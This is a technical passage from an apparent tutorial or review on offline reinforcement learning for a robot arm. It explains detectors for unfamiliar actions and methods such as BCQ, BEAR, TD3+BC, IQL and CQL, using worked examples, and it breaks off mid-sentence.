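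CPQ treats an action as probable under the behaviour policy if its code is probable under the standard Gaussian. This would make sense if the encoder reliably mapped unusual actions to improbable codes, but it isn't trained to do so, because the training objective contains only recorded actions. The encoder's output for 1 m/s is therefore an extrapolation, much like the critic's value for that action, and could easily have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which is close to the standard Gaussian.

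The score can also be high for common actions. Suppose the code for steering left has a mean of −1 and a deviation of 0.1, which makes it easy to decode. Its score is 2.31, although half the operators steered left. Even with a mean of 0, a deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 1.81, because a precise code is narrower than the standard Gaussian.

Averaged over the data, the divergence is at least as large as the information that the code carries about the action. If the code separates two equally common habits, the average score is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With eight equally common habits, the minimum is about 2.08. If the encoder always outputs the standard Gaussian, the code carries no information, every action scores 0, and the detector never raises an alarm. Because the value of d depends on how much the code encodes, a threshold from one dataset may be meaningless on another.

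### Adding noise and removing it

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds noise to a recorded action, and a network called the denoiser learns to recover the original from the noisy version, the noise level and the state. DOSER, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, turns this into a detector:

1. Draw a noise level σ at random, and a noise vector ε from a standard Gaussian.
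2. Add the noise to the proposed action: a_σ = a + σε.
3. Run the denoiser once to get an estimate â of the original action.
4. Compute the error ‖a − â‖, and flag the action if the error exceeds a threshold τ.

The threshold is a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. At the 99th percentile, the detector flags about 1% of the actions in that data. A separate diffusion model applies the same procedure to states.

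For the Gaussian speeds above, with a mean of 0.15 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the ideal denoiser shrinks a noisy speed's distance from the mean to a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + σ²) of its original value. When σ is 0.1 m/s, that fraction is 0.2. If the noise adds 0.1 m/s, a proposed speed of 0.2 m/s becomes 0.3 and the denoiser returns 0.18, an error of 0.02. With the same noise, a proposed speed of 1 m/s becomes 1.1 and the denoiser returns 0.34, an error of 0.66.

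With the box in the way, the result depends on the noise level σ. Suppose the recorded sideways speeds form two tight clusters around −0.2 and 0.2 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. When σ is 0.05, the noise might push a straight-ahead action to 0.05 m/s. The denoiser then moves it into the right-hand cluster, which gives an error of about 0.18, while a recorded detour has an error of about 0.01. When σ is 2, the noisy speed contains almost no information about the original, so the denoiser returns nearly the average. Going straight ahead then has an error of about 0.02 and a recorded detour about 0.18. This reverses the ranking, so the diffusion model has the same problem as the single Gaussian.

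DOSER draws the noise level σ from a range of 0.02 to 80, with a typical value of 0.5, so the same action can pass on one draw and fail on the next. Wang and colleagues argue that using several random noise levels makes the score more robust because each level hides a different amount of information, but each level also requires a separate run of the denoiser.

### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* detector trains several networks on the same prediction task from different random starting points. Its score is the variance or standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose five critic networks predict values of 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83 for a speed of 0.3 m/s. The standard deviation is 0.006. If their predictions for 1 m/s are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, the standard deviation is 0.37. The networks disagree more at 1 m/s because the training data don't constrain their predictions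 there as they do at 0.3 m/s.

A detector should measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, rather than *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance and remains however much data is collected. For example, the earlier approach tips the cup over one time in ten. The outcome of a single reach has a standard deviation of 0.3, however many reaches the operators record. But the typical error in the estimated rate of falls shrinks from 0.13 after five reaches to 0.013 after five hundred. An ensemble detector should respond to this error, not to the spread in outcomes.

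If all five networks train on the same five reaches and none of those reaches includes a fall, all five can predict with high confidence that the approach is safe. Training them from different starting points does not fill the gap in their shared data. Networks of the same type can also extrapolate in the same way, for instance by continuing the upward trend in speed to 1 m/s. Disagreement among the networks is therefore good evidence that the data don't settle whether an action is safe, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do.

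Ensembles also require a lot of computation. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that three leading methods that used critic ensembles to penalize value estimates needed up to 20, 50 and 500 critics.

*Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. For detection, an engineer leaves it on, passes the same state-action pair through the network many times, and uses the variance of the outputs as the score. This requires much less training than an ensemble, but the variance does not necessarily reflect the amount of training data.

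Suppose a network's output is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and dropout removes each one with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest to preserve the average. The standard deviation of the output is always one-thirtieth of the prediction. If the network predicts 0.82 at 0.3 m/s and 1.4 at 1 m/s, the deviations are 0.027 and 0.047. The second is larger only because the prediction is larger, and dividing each deviation by its prediction makes them equal. Real networks are less uniform, so their deviations can carry more information, but dropout by itself does not measure how often an action was recorded.

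### The dispute over random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) scores a state-action pair by the squared difference between the outputs of two networks. The prior has fixed random weights, and the predictor learns to match the prior's outputs on the recorded state-action pairs. The score should therefore be low near the recorded data and high elsewhere. The prior's outputs are arbitrary but depend only on its input, so randomness in the environment adds no noise to the training targets.

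RND began as a way to encourage exploration in online learning, where a high score marks a situation worth visiting. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested it on the same Walker2d actions as their CVAE and found that it gave recorded and altered actions almost the same scores. They suggested that RND suits images and small sets of possible actions better than continuous control.

Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on the same dataset and got a very different result. Their RND separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. Looking for the cause, they found one discrepancy in the earlier public code, where the predictor had two fewer layers than the prior. A predictor that is too small may fail to match the prior even on recorded actions, so familiar actions score high too. But the earlier paper did not list its final RND settings, so they drew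 no firm conclusion. They also avoided making the predictor larger than the prior, because on these tasks a larger predictor sometimes matched the prior on unfamiliar actions as well.

A detector that separates two sets of actions in a plot can still give a policy poor directions for improving its actions. Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic and trained a policy mainly to lower its RND score, which should have moved its actions toward the recorded ones. With most designs of the prior, including the usual one that joins state and action into a single input, the score stayed too high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones. Training succeeded only when the prior took the action as its input and used the state to rescale and shift its internal signals, a design known as FiLM. Poor directions are a serious problem for a training penalty but matter much less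 for a filter that only accepts or rejects actions.

In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) again argued that RND often discriminates too weakly. They trained against a distribution of random networks, which yields an implicit estimate of how often a state-action pair has occurred. The two Walker2d studies now matter little as tests of particular implementations, but their disagreement is still instructive because a difference in network size may have been enough to reverse the result. DOSER's 2026 comparison of detectors did not include RND.

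### How well does the diffusion detector work?

Wang and colleagues compared four detectors on a one-dimensional navigation task. The state is a position between −10 and 10, the action is a step between −1 and 1, and the target is 0. They built two datasets of 500,000 steps each by adding noise to the best action. The noise was up to 0.05 in either direction in the "expert" set and up to 0.5 in the "medium" set. They scored every state-action pair with DOSER's diffusion model, a CVAE's reconstruction error, an ensemble of five networks, and dropout with 20 runs per pair.

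The results are coloured maps with no detection rates. The diffusion score follows the recorded region closely, the CVAE does less well, and the ensemble and dropout often fail to mark unrecorded actions. Wang and colleagues say that the ensemble confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Another explanation fits the set-up at least as well. If the next position is the old position plus the step, five networks can all learn that sum and predict correctly for steps that no recording contains. Their agreement would be justified, but the test counts it as a failure because the only criterion is whether the action was recorded.

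A second test compared the diffusion detector with the CVAE on MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The diffusion detector did better on every dataset shown, but this evidence is also visual. Other plots show how a diffusion model trained on one dataset scores actions from another. In one case, HalfCheetah's "medium-expert" data counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the "medium" data, although part of the medium-expert data also comes from a mediocre policy.

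The appendix gives detection rates only for the diffusion detector. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 recorded state-action pairs from D4RL and made 5,000 unfamiliar ones by adding Gaussian noise to the actions. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's errors on the recorded pairs.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Altered actions caught | Familiar actions flagged | Share of alarms that were right | AUROC |
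|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.9% | 98.5% | 0.964 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 1.000 |

The perfect result in the last row is the least informative, because a simple range check would catch nearly all of those actions unless the researchers clipped the noisy commands. Each motor command in these simulated tasks lies between −1 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 leaves a command that started at 0 within those limits only 16% of the time, and the robot has several motors, so all of its commands would rarely stay in range together. The 0.5 row is closer to the hard cases, and the detector missed 42% of the altered actions there. Some of those misses may not be errors, because a slightly altered action can still be one the behaviour policy would take.

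The false-alarm rate of 43 in 5,000 is less impressive than it looks because it reflects the choice of the 99th percentile. The familiar pairs also came from the original dataset, so the test does not show how often the detector would flag new actions by the same operators.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether reconstruction error tracks density. On an artificial mixture of four Gaussians, where the true density is known, the correlation between reconstruction error and negative log-likelihood was 0.97. On HalfCheetah recordings it was 0.78, but there they had to estimate the likelihood with a CVAE. They present reconstruction error as more reliable than likelihood, citing likelihood's failures on images. But the 0.97 correlation suggests that the two scores measure much the same thing in low dimensions, and that most of the benefit may come from a model flexible enough to represent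 several habits.

Their only numerical comparison with other detectors uses data from outside robotics. The diffusion detector won clearly on heart-rhythm records and narrowly on one set of computer-network records, but lost on a second network set. The comparison did not include an ensemble, dropout, RND or a CVAE. For robot actions, they give plots that favour diffusion over three alternatives, but report numbers only for diffusion.

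### How often is an alarm right?

Half the actions in the appendix test were unfamiliar, so an alarm was more likely to be correct than it would be if unfamiliar actions were rare. If a policy proposes 10,000 actions and 200 of them (2%) are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of these raises 160 correct alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 familiar actions, it raises 490 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its 650 alarms are correct.

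If half the proposals were OOD, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. DOSER's results depend on the base rate in the same way. With noise of 0.5, 98.5% of alarms were correct on the balanced test, but only 58% would be correct at a base rate of 2%. With noise of 5, the detector catches every OOD action, but still only 70% of its alarms would be correct at that base rate.

The base rate of OOD proposals can also change during training. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the share of the policy's proposals that the detector accepts as familiar rises as training proceeds. If the detector is roughly correct, OOD proposals are becoming rarer, and a growing share of its alarms is false.

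Lowering the threshold catches more OOD actions but makes false alarms more common. DOSER uses the 99th percentile for most of its walking and running tasks, the 80th for several datasets of expert behaviour, and the 60th for one dataset in which a simulated hand spins a pen. At the 80th percentile, a fifth of the recorded actions count as OOD. If 2% of the actions being checked were OOD, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct, even if the detector missed nothing. Wang and colleagues found that lower thresholds improved the resulting policies' performance in simulation when the recorded behaviour was narrow. Comparing thresholds this way on a physical robot would require running each policy on it.

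Small datasets make the threshold unreliable. With 200 recorded actions, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three largest errors, so one slip by an operator can change it a lot. A detector can also fit its training actions closely and then flag ordinary new ones. An engineer can check for this by setting the threshold on recordings kept out of training. In the cup task, these recordings should be complete reaches, because rows a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and randomly chosen rows would have close copies in the training set.

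## How can training avoid unfamiliar actions?

Unrecorded actions affect training when the Bellman targets use their estimated values and when the policy is updated to favor the actions with the highest estimates. A training method can therefore restrict which actions the policy chooses, or compute the targets from recorded actions only.

The strictest approach is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, including the mistakes, and needs no critic. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that cloning can perform poorly when a dataset mixes expert recordings with irrelevant behaviour. The methods below are designed to outperform the operators while keeping the policy close to their recorded actions.

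### Choosing among likely actions

BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) is the method that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced alongside their Hopper experiments. It picks an action in three steps:

1. A CVAE trained on the recordings generates n actions that the operators might plausibly have taken in the current state.
2. A second network shifts each of these actions by at most Φ, in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.
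3. The policy takes the shifted action with the highest estimate.

The same procedure supplies the next action in the Bellman target. Suppose the generator reproduces the operators' free-space speeds, spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 m/s. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy imitates them and averages 0.15 m/s. With n = 10, the fastest candidate averages 0.27 m/s, and a Φ of 0.02 m/s can raise that to 0.29 m/s. The policy still cannot choose 1 m/s, however high the critic's value estimate for it. If n grows without limit and Φ covers the whole action range, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning.

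Fujimoto and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified version that stores values in a table. If outcomes are deterministic and the data includes an action taken from every recorded next state (unless the episode ends there), this version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Recordings of complete reaches meet the second condition, but they don't meet the first because outcomes depend on chance. For example, five recordings of a risky approach may not include a fall.

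In simulation, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on the three kinds of data on which DDPG had failed. It also did so on 100,000 steps from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy the rest. On clean expert recordings, plain behavioural cloning did better than BCQ.

### Matching the support instead of the frequencies

Kumar and colleagues thought that BCQ still kept the policy too close to the action frequencies in the data. Suppose the operators tried ten speeds equally often in every state, and one speed is the best. The dataset is excellent for learning because it includes the results of every speed, but a policy that has to match the recorded frequencies can choose the best speed only 10% of the time.

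Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), tries to match only the support. It aims for a policy from the set

$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\{\pi : \pi(a|s)=0 \ \text{whenever}\ \pi_\beta(a|s)<\varepsilon\}$$

A policy in this set never takes an action that the operators took with probability below ε, but it can divide probability among the remaining actions in any way. For example, if the operators used ten speeds equally often and ε = 0.05, the policy can choose the best speed every time.

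The experiments supported the argument. BCQ did poorly on data from a random policy, while BEAR exceeded the average return in that data. BEAR also consistently beat BCQ on a million steps of data from a partly trained policy, where BCQ's returns were often close to those of behaviour cloning.

### What the restriction costs

Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

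$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s)-V^*(s)|\big]\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

The left side is the gap in expected return between the policy after many rounds of training and the best policy, averaged over starting states ρ₀. On the right, Π is the set of policies that training may use, μ is the distribution of the data, and δ is a limit on the critic's error relative to its own targets. C(Π) is a concentrability coefficient, which grows as the allowed policies visit states that are rare in the data. It equals 1 if the only allowed policy is the one that produced the data. α(Π) is the most that the restriction can lower the value in a single Bellman update, because Π may exclude the best action.

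Enlarging Π raises C and lowers α. The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers for the cup task, where γ is 0.99 and no return exceeds 1. It includes a factor of 2 on the first term, which appears in the appendix proof but not in the stated theorem. The average fitting error is 0.00001 in every row, although in practice it would grow with the number of unfamiliar actions.

| Allowed policies | C | α | Critic's errors | Lost opportunities | Bound |
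|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour policy only | 1 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Any policy within the support | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Any policy at all | 10 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |

The middle row has the smallest bound, which illustrates the argument for BEAR. But the example assumes a fitting error of 0.00001, which is implausibly small. With an error of 0.001, the critic's errors would contribute 19.8 even in the first row, which is too large to be informative for a task whose returns cannot exceed 1. The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to certify a robot.

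A second theorem limits C for the support set:

$$C(\Pi_\varepsilon)\le C(\pi_\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here f(ε) is the fraction of the data made up by the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach. If that fraction is 0.1% and ε is 0.01, the bracket comes to about 98,000. Careful operators seldom visit states near the edge of safe operation, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for small robot datasets.

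### Comparing two handfuls of actions

Computing the support exactly would require knowing π_β. BEAR instead draws a few actions x from a model of the behaviour policy and a few actions y from the new policy, and compares the two samples with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The kernel k measures the similarity of two actions, and a bar marks its average over all pairs. The first two terms pair actions within one sample, including each action with itself, and the last term pairs actions across the two samples. One choice of kernel is exp(−|x − y|), where x and y are speeds in metres per second. Suppose the operators' sample is 0.1 and 0.3 m/s. A policy that always picks 0.3 m/s has a squared MMD of 0.09, and one that always picks 1 m/s has 1.01. BEAR maximizes the critic's estimate while keeping the average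 MMD below a limit.

With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only when the action frequencies match exactly, a requirement BEAR was designed to avoid. Kumar and colleagues therefore rely on small samples, which are too coarse to reveal those frequencies. In their simulations with up to about ten samples, MMD often rated samples from a bell-shaped distribution as slightly closer to samples from a uniform distribution over the same range than to other samples from the bell-shaped one. BEAR also performed a little better with four samples than with ten. Using small samples is an approximation that happens to help, and they left a theoretically sound method for many dimensions to future work.

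The approximation fails when the operators handle the same situation in two ways. In the earlier box example, they steer left or right at 0.2 m/s. With the same kernel, always taking the right-hand detour gets 0.16. Always driving straight into the box, an action not in the recorded data, gets 0.20, which is only slightly worse.

Benchmark results support this. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) built a common framework that lets researchers replace MMD with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares frequencies. Kumar and colleagues had found KL worse than MMD on medium-quality data, even after careful tuning, but *BRAC+* (2021) found KL generally better. On recordings that combined a mediocre and an expert policy for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, MMD gave unfamiliar actions a low penalty and failed to beat behaviour cloning. That comparison used only three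 runs per setting, but the box example shows why mixed data would produce this result.

### One extra term in the policy's objective

TD3+BC drops the generator and the MMD. It starts from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a cloning term to the policy's objective:

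$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|}$$

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action a. Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the balance the same whether an engineer scores a grasp as 1 or 1,000. Fujimoto and Gu set the weight α, which is unrelated to the α in BEAR's bound, to 2.5 and also rescaled the states. Values of 2 and 3 worked about equally well, but performance fell on some tasks at 1, which favours imitation, or at 4, which favours the critic.

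In the cup task, moving 1 m/s faster for a tenth of a second carries the gripper an extra 10 cm. That saves five later steps at 0.2 m/s, which raises the return by about 5%. If the critic estimates this gain correctly, the two terms balance at 2.5 × 0.05 / 2, or about 0.06 m/s above the average recorded speed. An average of 0.15 m/s becomes 0.21 m/s, which is well within the data. But if the critic's estimate is ten times too high, they balance at 0.78 m/s. The imitation term's pull grows as the action moves away from the recorded average, but it sets no limit, so a steep enough error in the critic can still move the action far from that average.

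Fujimoto and Gu reported that their method achieved a total score of 979 over 15 simulated datasets and took 39 minutes to train. Fisher-BRC, a much more complicated method, scored 975 and took over two hours.

The most important finding for safety in "A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" is that a policy trained offline can perform very differently from one episode to the next. The paper compares each finished policy's worst episode out of ten with its average. The gap was small for policies trained online with TD3 but large for every offline method tested, including the paper's own, TD3+BC. TD3+BC always outputs the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy can't be the cause. The paper suggests that the robot may be drifting into unfamiliar states. Most comparisons in this field report average scores, which can hide occasional falls.

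### Learning values from recorded actions only

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) removed unrecorded actions from value learning altogether. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses a statistic called an *expectile* to estimate the value of the better recorded actions. Using the recorded next action in each target would also exclude unrecorded actions, but the critic would then learn the value of continuing to act like the operators.

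The τ-expectile of a set of values x is the number m that minimises the average of

$$|\tau-\mathbb{1}(x<m)|\,(x-m)^2$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when x is below m and 0 otherwise. Values above m therefore have weight τ, and values below it have weight 1 − τ. When τ is 0.5, the weights are equal and m is the mean. Suppose the values 0 and 10 are equally common and τ is 0.9. The minimum lies where the two pulls balance:

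$$0.1\,(m-0)=0.9\,(10-m)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=9$$

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest value in the data, so implicit Q-learning (IQL) can approximate a maximum over recorded actions without searching among unrecorded ones.

At any fixed τ, however, the result still depends on how common the good action is:

| Share of rows with value 10 (the rest are 0) | Mean | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
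|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |

An excellent action that appears in 1% of rows hardly affects the 0.9-expectile. Raising the expectile level τ increases its influence, but would do the same for a mistake that turned out well by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise in finite samples. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for most tasks and 0.9 for mazes.

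### Why luck must not count as skill

Applying an expectile directly to the Bellman targets would make the critic systematically favour risky actions. The targets differ because the operators took different actions, but also because the same action had different outcomes by chance. Suppose a fast approach to the cup is worth 10 half the time and 0 when it knocks the cup over, while a slow approach is always worth 8. The 0.9-expectile of the fast approach's outcomes is 9, so it appears better than the slow one, although it is worth only 5 on average. On a physical robot, the bad outcome may be a collision.

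IQL avoids this by training two functions with two different losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L_2^\tau(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

L₂^τ is the weighted square defined above. The critic Q uses an ordinary squared loss, so it averages over random outcomes and learns 5 for the fast approach and 8 for the slow one. The second function, V, depends only on the state and is the expectile of those averages. If both approaches are equally common, V is 7.7, close to the value of the better action.

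This separation works only if there are enough recordings to average over. If the dataset contains two fast approaches from similar states, there is a 25% chance that both succeeded. Q would then be 10, and V would favor the fast approach. No choice of loss can correct this, because the recordings themselves would overstate how often the fast approach succeeds.

After learning the values, IQL trains a policy by weighted imitation, maximising the average of exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) log π(a|s) over recorded actions. With β = 3, an action whose Q is 0.3 above V gets about six times the weight of one whose Q is 0.3 below. When β is near zero, the policy copies the operators, and a larger β makes it favour the best recorded actions.

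IQL protects the critic more than the robot, because the robot can still take actions that IQL never evaluates in training. The policy in the original experiments was a single Gaussian, so with two equally common detours around the box, it would centre on the average of the two, which is driving straight into the box.

### How the methods compared in 2021

The table shows results that Kostrikov and colleagues compiled from D4RL. Each dataset's score runs from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert, and each column is the sum of these scores over several datasets. CQL is a competing method that lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions.

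| Method | Walking and running (9) | Ant mazes (6) | Kitchen arm (3) | Robot hand (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 467 | 100 | 155 | 105 |
| BEAR | – | – | 0 | 25 |
| TD3+BC | 677 | 164 | – | – |
| CQL | 699 | 304 | 145 | 94 |
| IQL | 692 | 378 | 160 | 118 |

IQL's main advantage was in the mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of several recorded routes because few or no recordings go all the way to the goal. It barely improved on copying in the kitchen and hand tasks, which most resemble work with a physical arm. BEAR scored zero in the kitchen, although it had looked strong on its own tests two years earlier. The table doesn't show why, but the result is a reason not to trust a method based on one family of tasks.

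These scores and the ranking are out of date, but the methods remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) uses IQL and describes obtaining a policy from it either by weighted imitation or with an objective like that of TD3+BC. The second option evaluates the critic on the policy's own actions, which may not appear in the data, but errors on those actions can no longer inflate the critic's training targets.

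### Policies with more than one habit

Recent work has mainly changed the form of the policy. A diffusion or flow policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several steps, so different noise can lead to the left detour or the right one. Diffusion-QL (2023) trains such a policy, as TD3+BC does, to produce actions that get a high value from the critic and resemble the recordings. In *Moment Matching Q-Learning*, Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026) justify such policies by pointing out that datasets are growing larger and more varied, and that a simpler policy cannot represent the mixed behaviour in them.

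Generating actions through repeated denoising is slow. The arm has 100 milliseconds for each decision, and if one pass through the network takes 5 milliseconds, 20 denoising steps use all of it. Training is slower too, because computing the Bellman targets requires sampling new actions from the policy. FQL, a 2025 method, trains a second network to reproduce the flow policy's output in one step.

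Liang and colleagues train the policy to skip many denoising steps at once. The network takes a very noisy action and a slightly less noisy one to the same lower noise level, and an MMD penalty pushes the two resulting distributions to match. They use MMD to train the policy to sample quickly, whereas BEAR used it to compare the policy's actions directly with samples from a behaviour model. They report D4RL scores comparable with those of rival methods, with less computation.

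### When the behaviour model is wrong

All of these policies depend on a model of what the operators would do, and that model can be wrong in the same places as the critic. BEAR draws its comparison samples from a single Gaussian passed through a squashing function, so it may compare the policy with straight-ahead actions that no operator took beside the box. BCQ's CVAE can make the same mistake if its latent code doesn't separate left detours from right ones. TD3+BC has no separate behaviour model, but its policy outputs one action per state, and the action with the smallest average squared distance from both detours is straight ahead.

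A diffusion policy can represent both detours, but it will still occasionally generate an action that nobody recorded. Sampling several actions and choosing the one a critic rates highest can make the policy take such actions more often. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are unlike anything in the data. A set of ten samples then contains at least one unfamiliar action about 10% of the time, and a set of a hundred does so 63% of the time. If the critic overrates these actions, the policy will select one whenever it appears. Drawing more candidates therefore increases the chance of finding both good recorded actions and the generator's errors.

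Unfamiliar states are harder still, because the generator itself is extrapolating there. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe Diffusion-QL as often unstable in such states. They trained the policy network to reconstruct the state as well as denoise the action, so that it would learn features that carry over to new situations. In a navigation task with parts of the map missing from the data, including the region around the goal, they reported a 167% improvement over the competing baseline. Their method can improve the policy's actions in unfamiliar states, but the data still contain no evidence about which actions are safe there.

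## How can a critic be made pessimistic about unfamiliar actions?

Training moves a policy towards the actions the critic rates highest, so changing the ratings can keep the policy near the recorded actions without an explicit restriction. *Pessimism* means deliberately lowering the critic's estimates where data are scarce. The policy is still allowed to choose 1 m/s, but training won't favour that speed if its estimate is below those for recorded speeds.

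### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the critic's loss. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here y is the Bellman target, so the squared term is the ordinary critic loss. The first term lowers the estimates for actions drawn from μ, a distribution close to the current policy, and the second raises the estimates for recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of both. CQL needs no model of the behaviour policy.

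If the critic is a table with one entry per action, each update has an exact result:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The new estimate is the average target ȳ minus an amount that depends on how much more often μ picks the action than the operators did. Suppose the operators used three speeds, μ equals the new policy, and α is 0.01.

| Speed | Operators | New policy | Ratio | Shift in the estimate |
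|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | +0.008 |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | +0.0025 |
| Fast | 10% | 60% | 6 | −0.05 |

The shift averages −0.028 over the new policy's choices and zero over the operators' choices. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the policy's loss of value as the Pearson χ² divergence, the sum of (π − π_β)²/π_β over all actions. This sum is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise.

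Bootstrapping accumulates these shifts just as it accumulates errors. If every state in a 20-step reach had the probabilities in the table, the policy's estimated value at the start would fall from 0.82 to 0.30.

The usual version of CQL makes μ(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), so it pushes down hardest on the highest estimates. The scale of the rewards determines how much harder. If the estimates are 0.8 for a recorded speed and 1.4 for an unseen one, the unseen speed gets 65% of the downward push. If the engineer scored a grasp as 10 instead of 1, the estimates would be 8 and 14, and the unseen speed would get 99.8%.

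### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the policy's value is at most the true value in every recorded state, with high probability. This bound applies to the average over the actions the policy might take, not to each action, and the estimates for the slow and medium speeds in the table rose above their targets. An engineer checking one proposed action therefore can't assume that CQL underestimates its value.

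Dropping the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions still gives a lower bound for every action, but a much looser one. On medium-quality Hopper data, this simpler version underestimated the policy's return by 157 points on average, compared with 7 for full CQL.

The necessary α also depends on the amount of data, because it has to outweigh sampling error. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings from a state, so with a quarter of the data, α must be twice as large. If the policy copies the operators exactly, the average shift is zero, so no α can offset the sampling error.

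The proof assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a non-zero probability in every recorded state. The speed of 1 m/s has zero probability, so the formula for the shift would divide by zero. No row at 1 m/s supplies a target to oppose the loss's downward push, so a table entry for that speed would keep falling throughout training. A neural network ties the estimate to those of nearby speeds, which may slow the fall but sets no definite limit. Kumar and colleagues extended their bound to linear critics and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. CQL's guarantee is therefore weakest for completely unrecorded actions, where it is most needed.

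In the CQL paper's simulations, the method's clearest gains came from data that mixed several policies. On Walker2d recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert, CQL scored 99, while BEAR and behaviour cloning each scored 11. The results for a simulated hand were less consistent. CQL beat behaviour cloning on human demonstrations of turning a pen, but on a larger "cloned" pen dataset it scored about 40 and behaviour cloning scored 57. These comparisons are now dated, though researchers still use CQL as a standard baseline in 2026.

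CQL can also penalise a good action because it is rare. If a policy always picks an action that the operators chose with probability p, the χ² divergence is 1/p − 1. That is 1 for an action they chose half the time, 9 for one they chose 10% of the time and 99 for one they chose 1% of the time. BEAR matches only the support to avoid this problem. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert recordings of Walker2d and HalfCheetah with random ones, and CQL's scores fell as the random share grew.

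### Subtracting the disagreement between critics

CQL lowers an estimate according to how often the policy and the operators choose the action. An ensemble penalty uses the spread of several critics' estimates, the same disagreement that can serve as a detector. A common rule scores each action by the mean minus k standard deviations:

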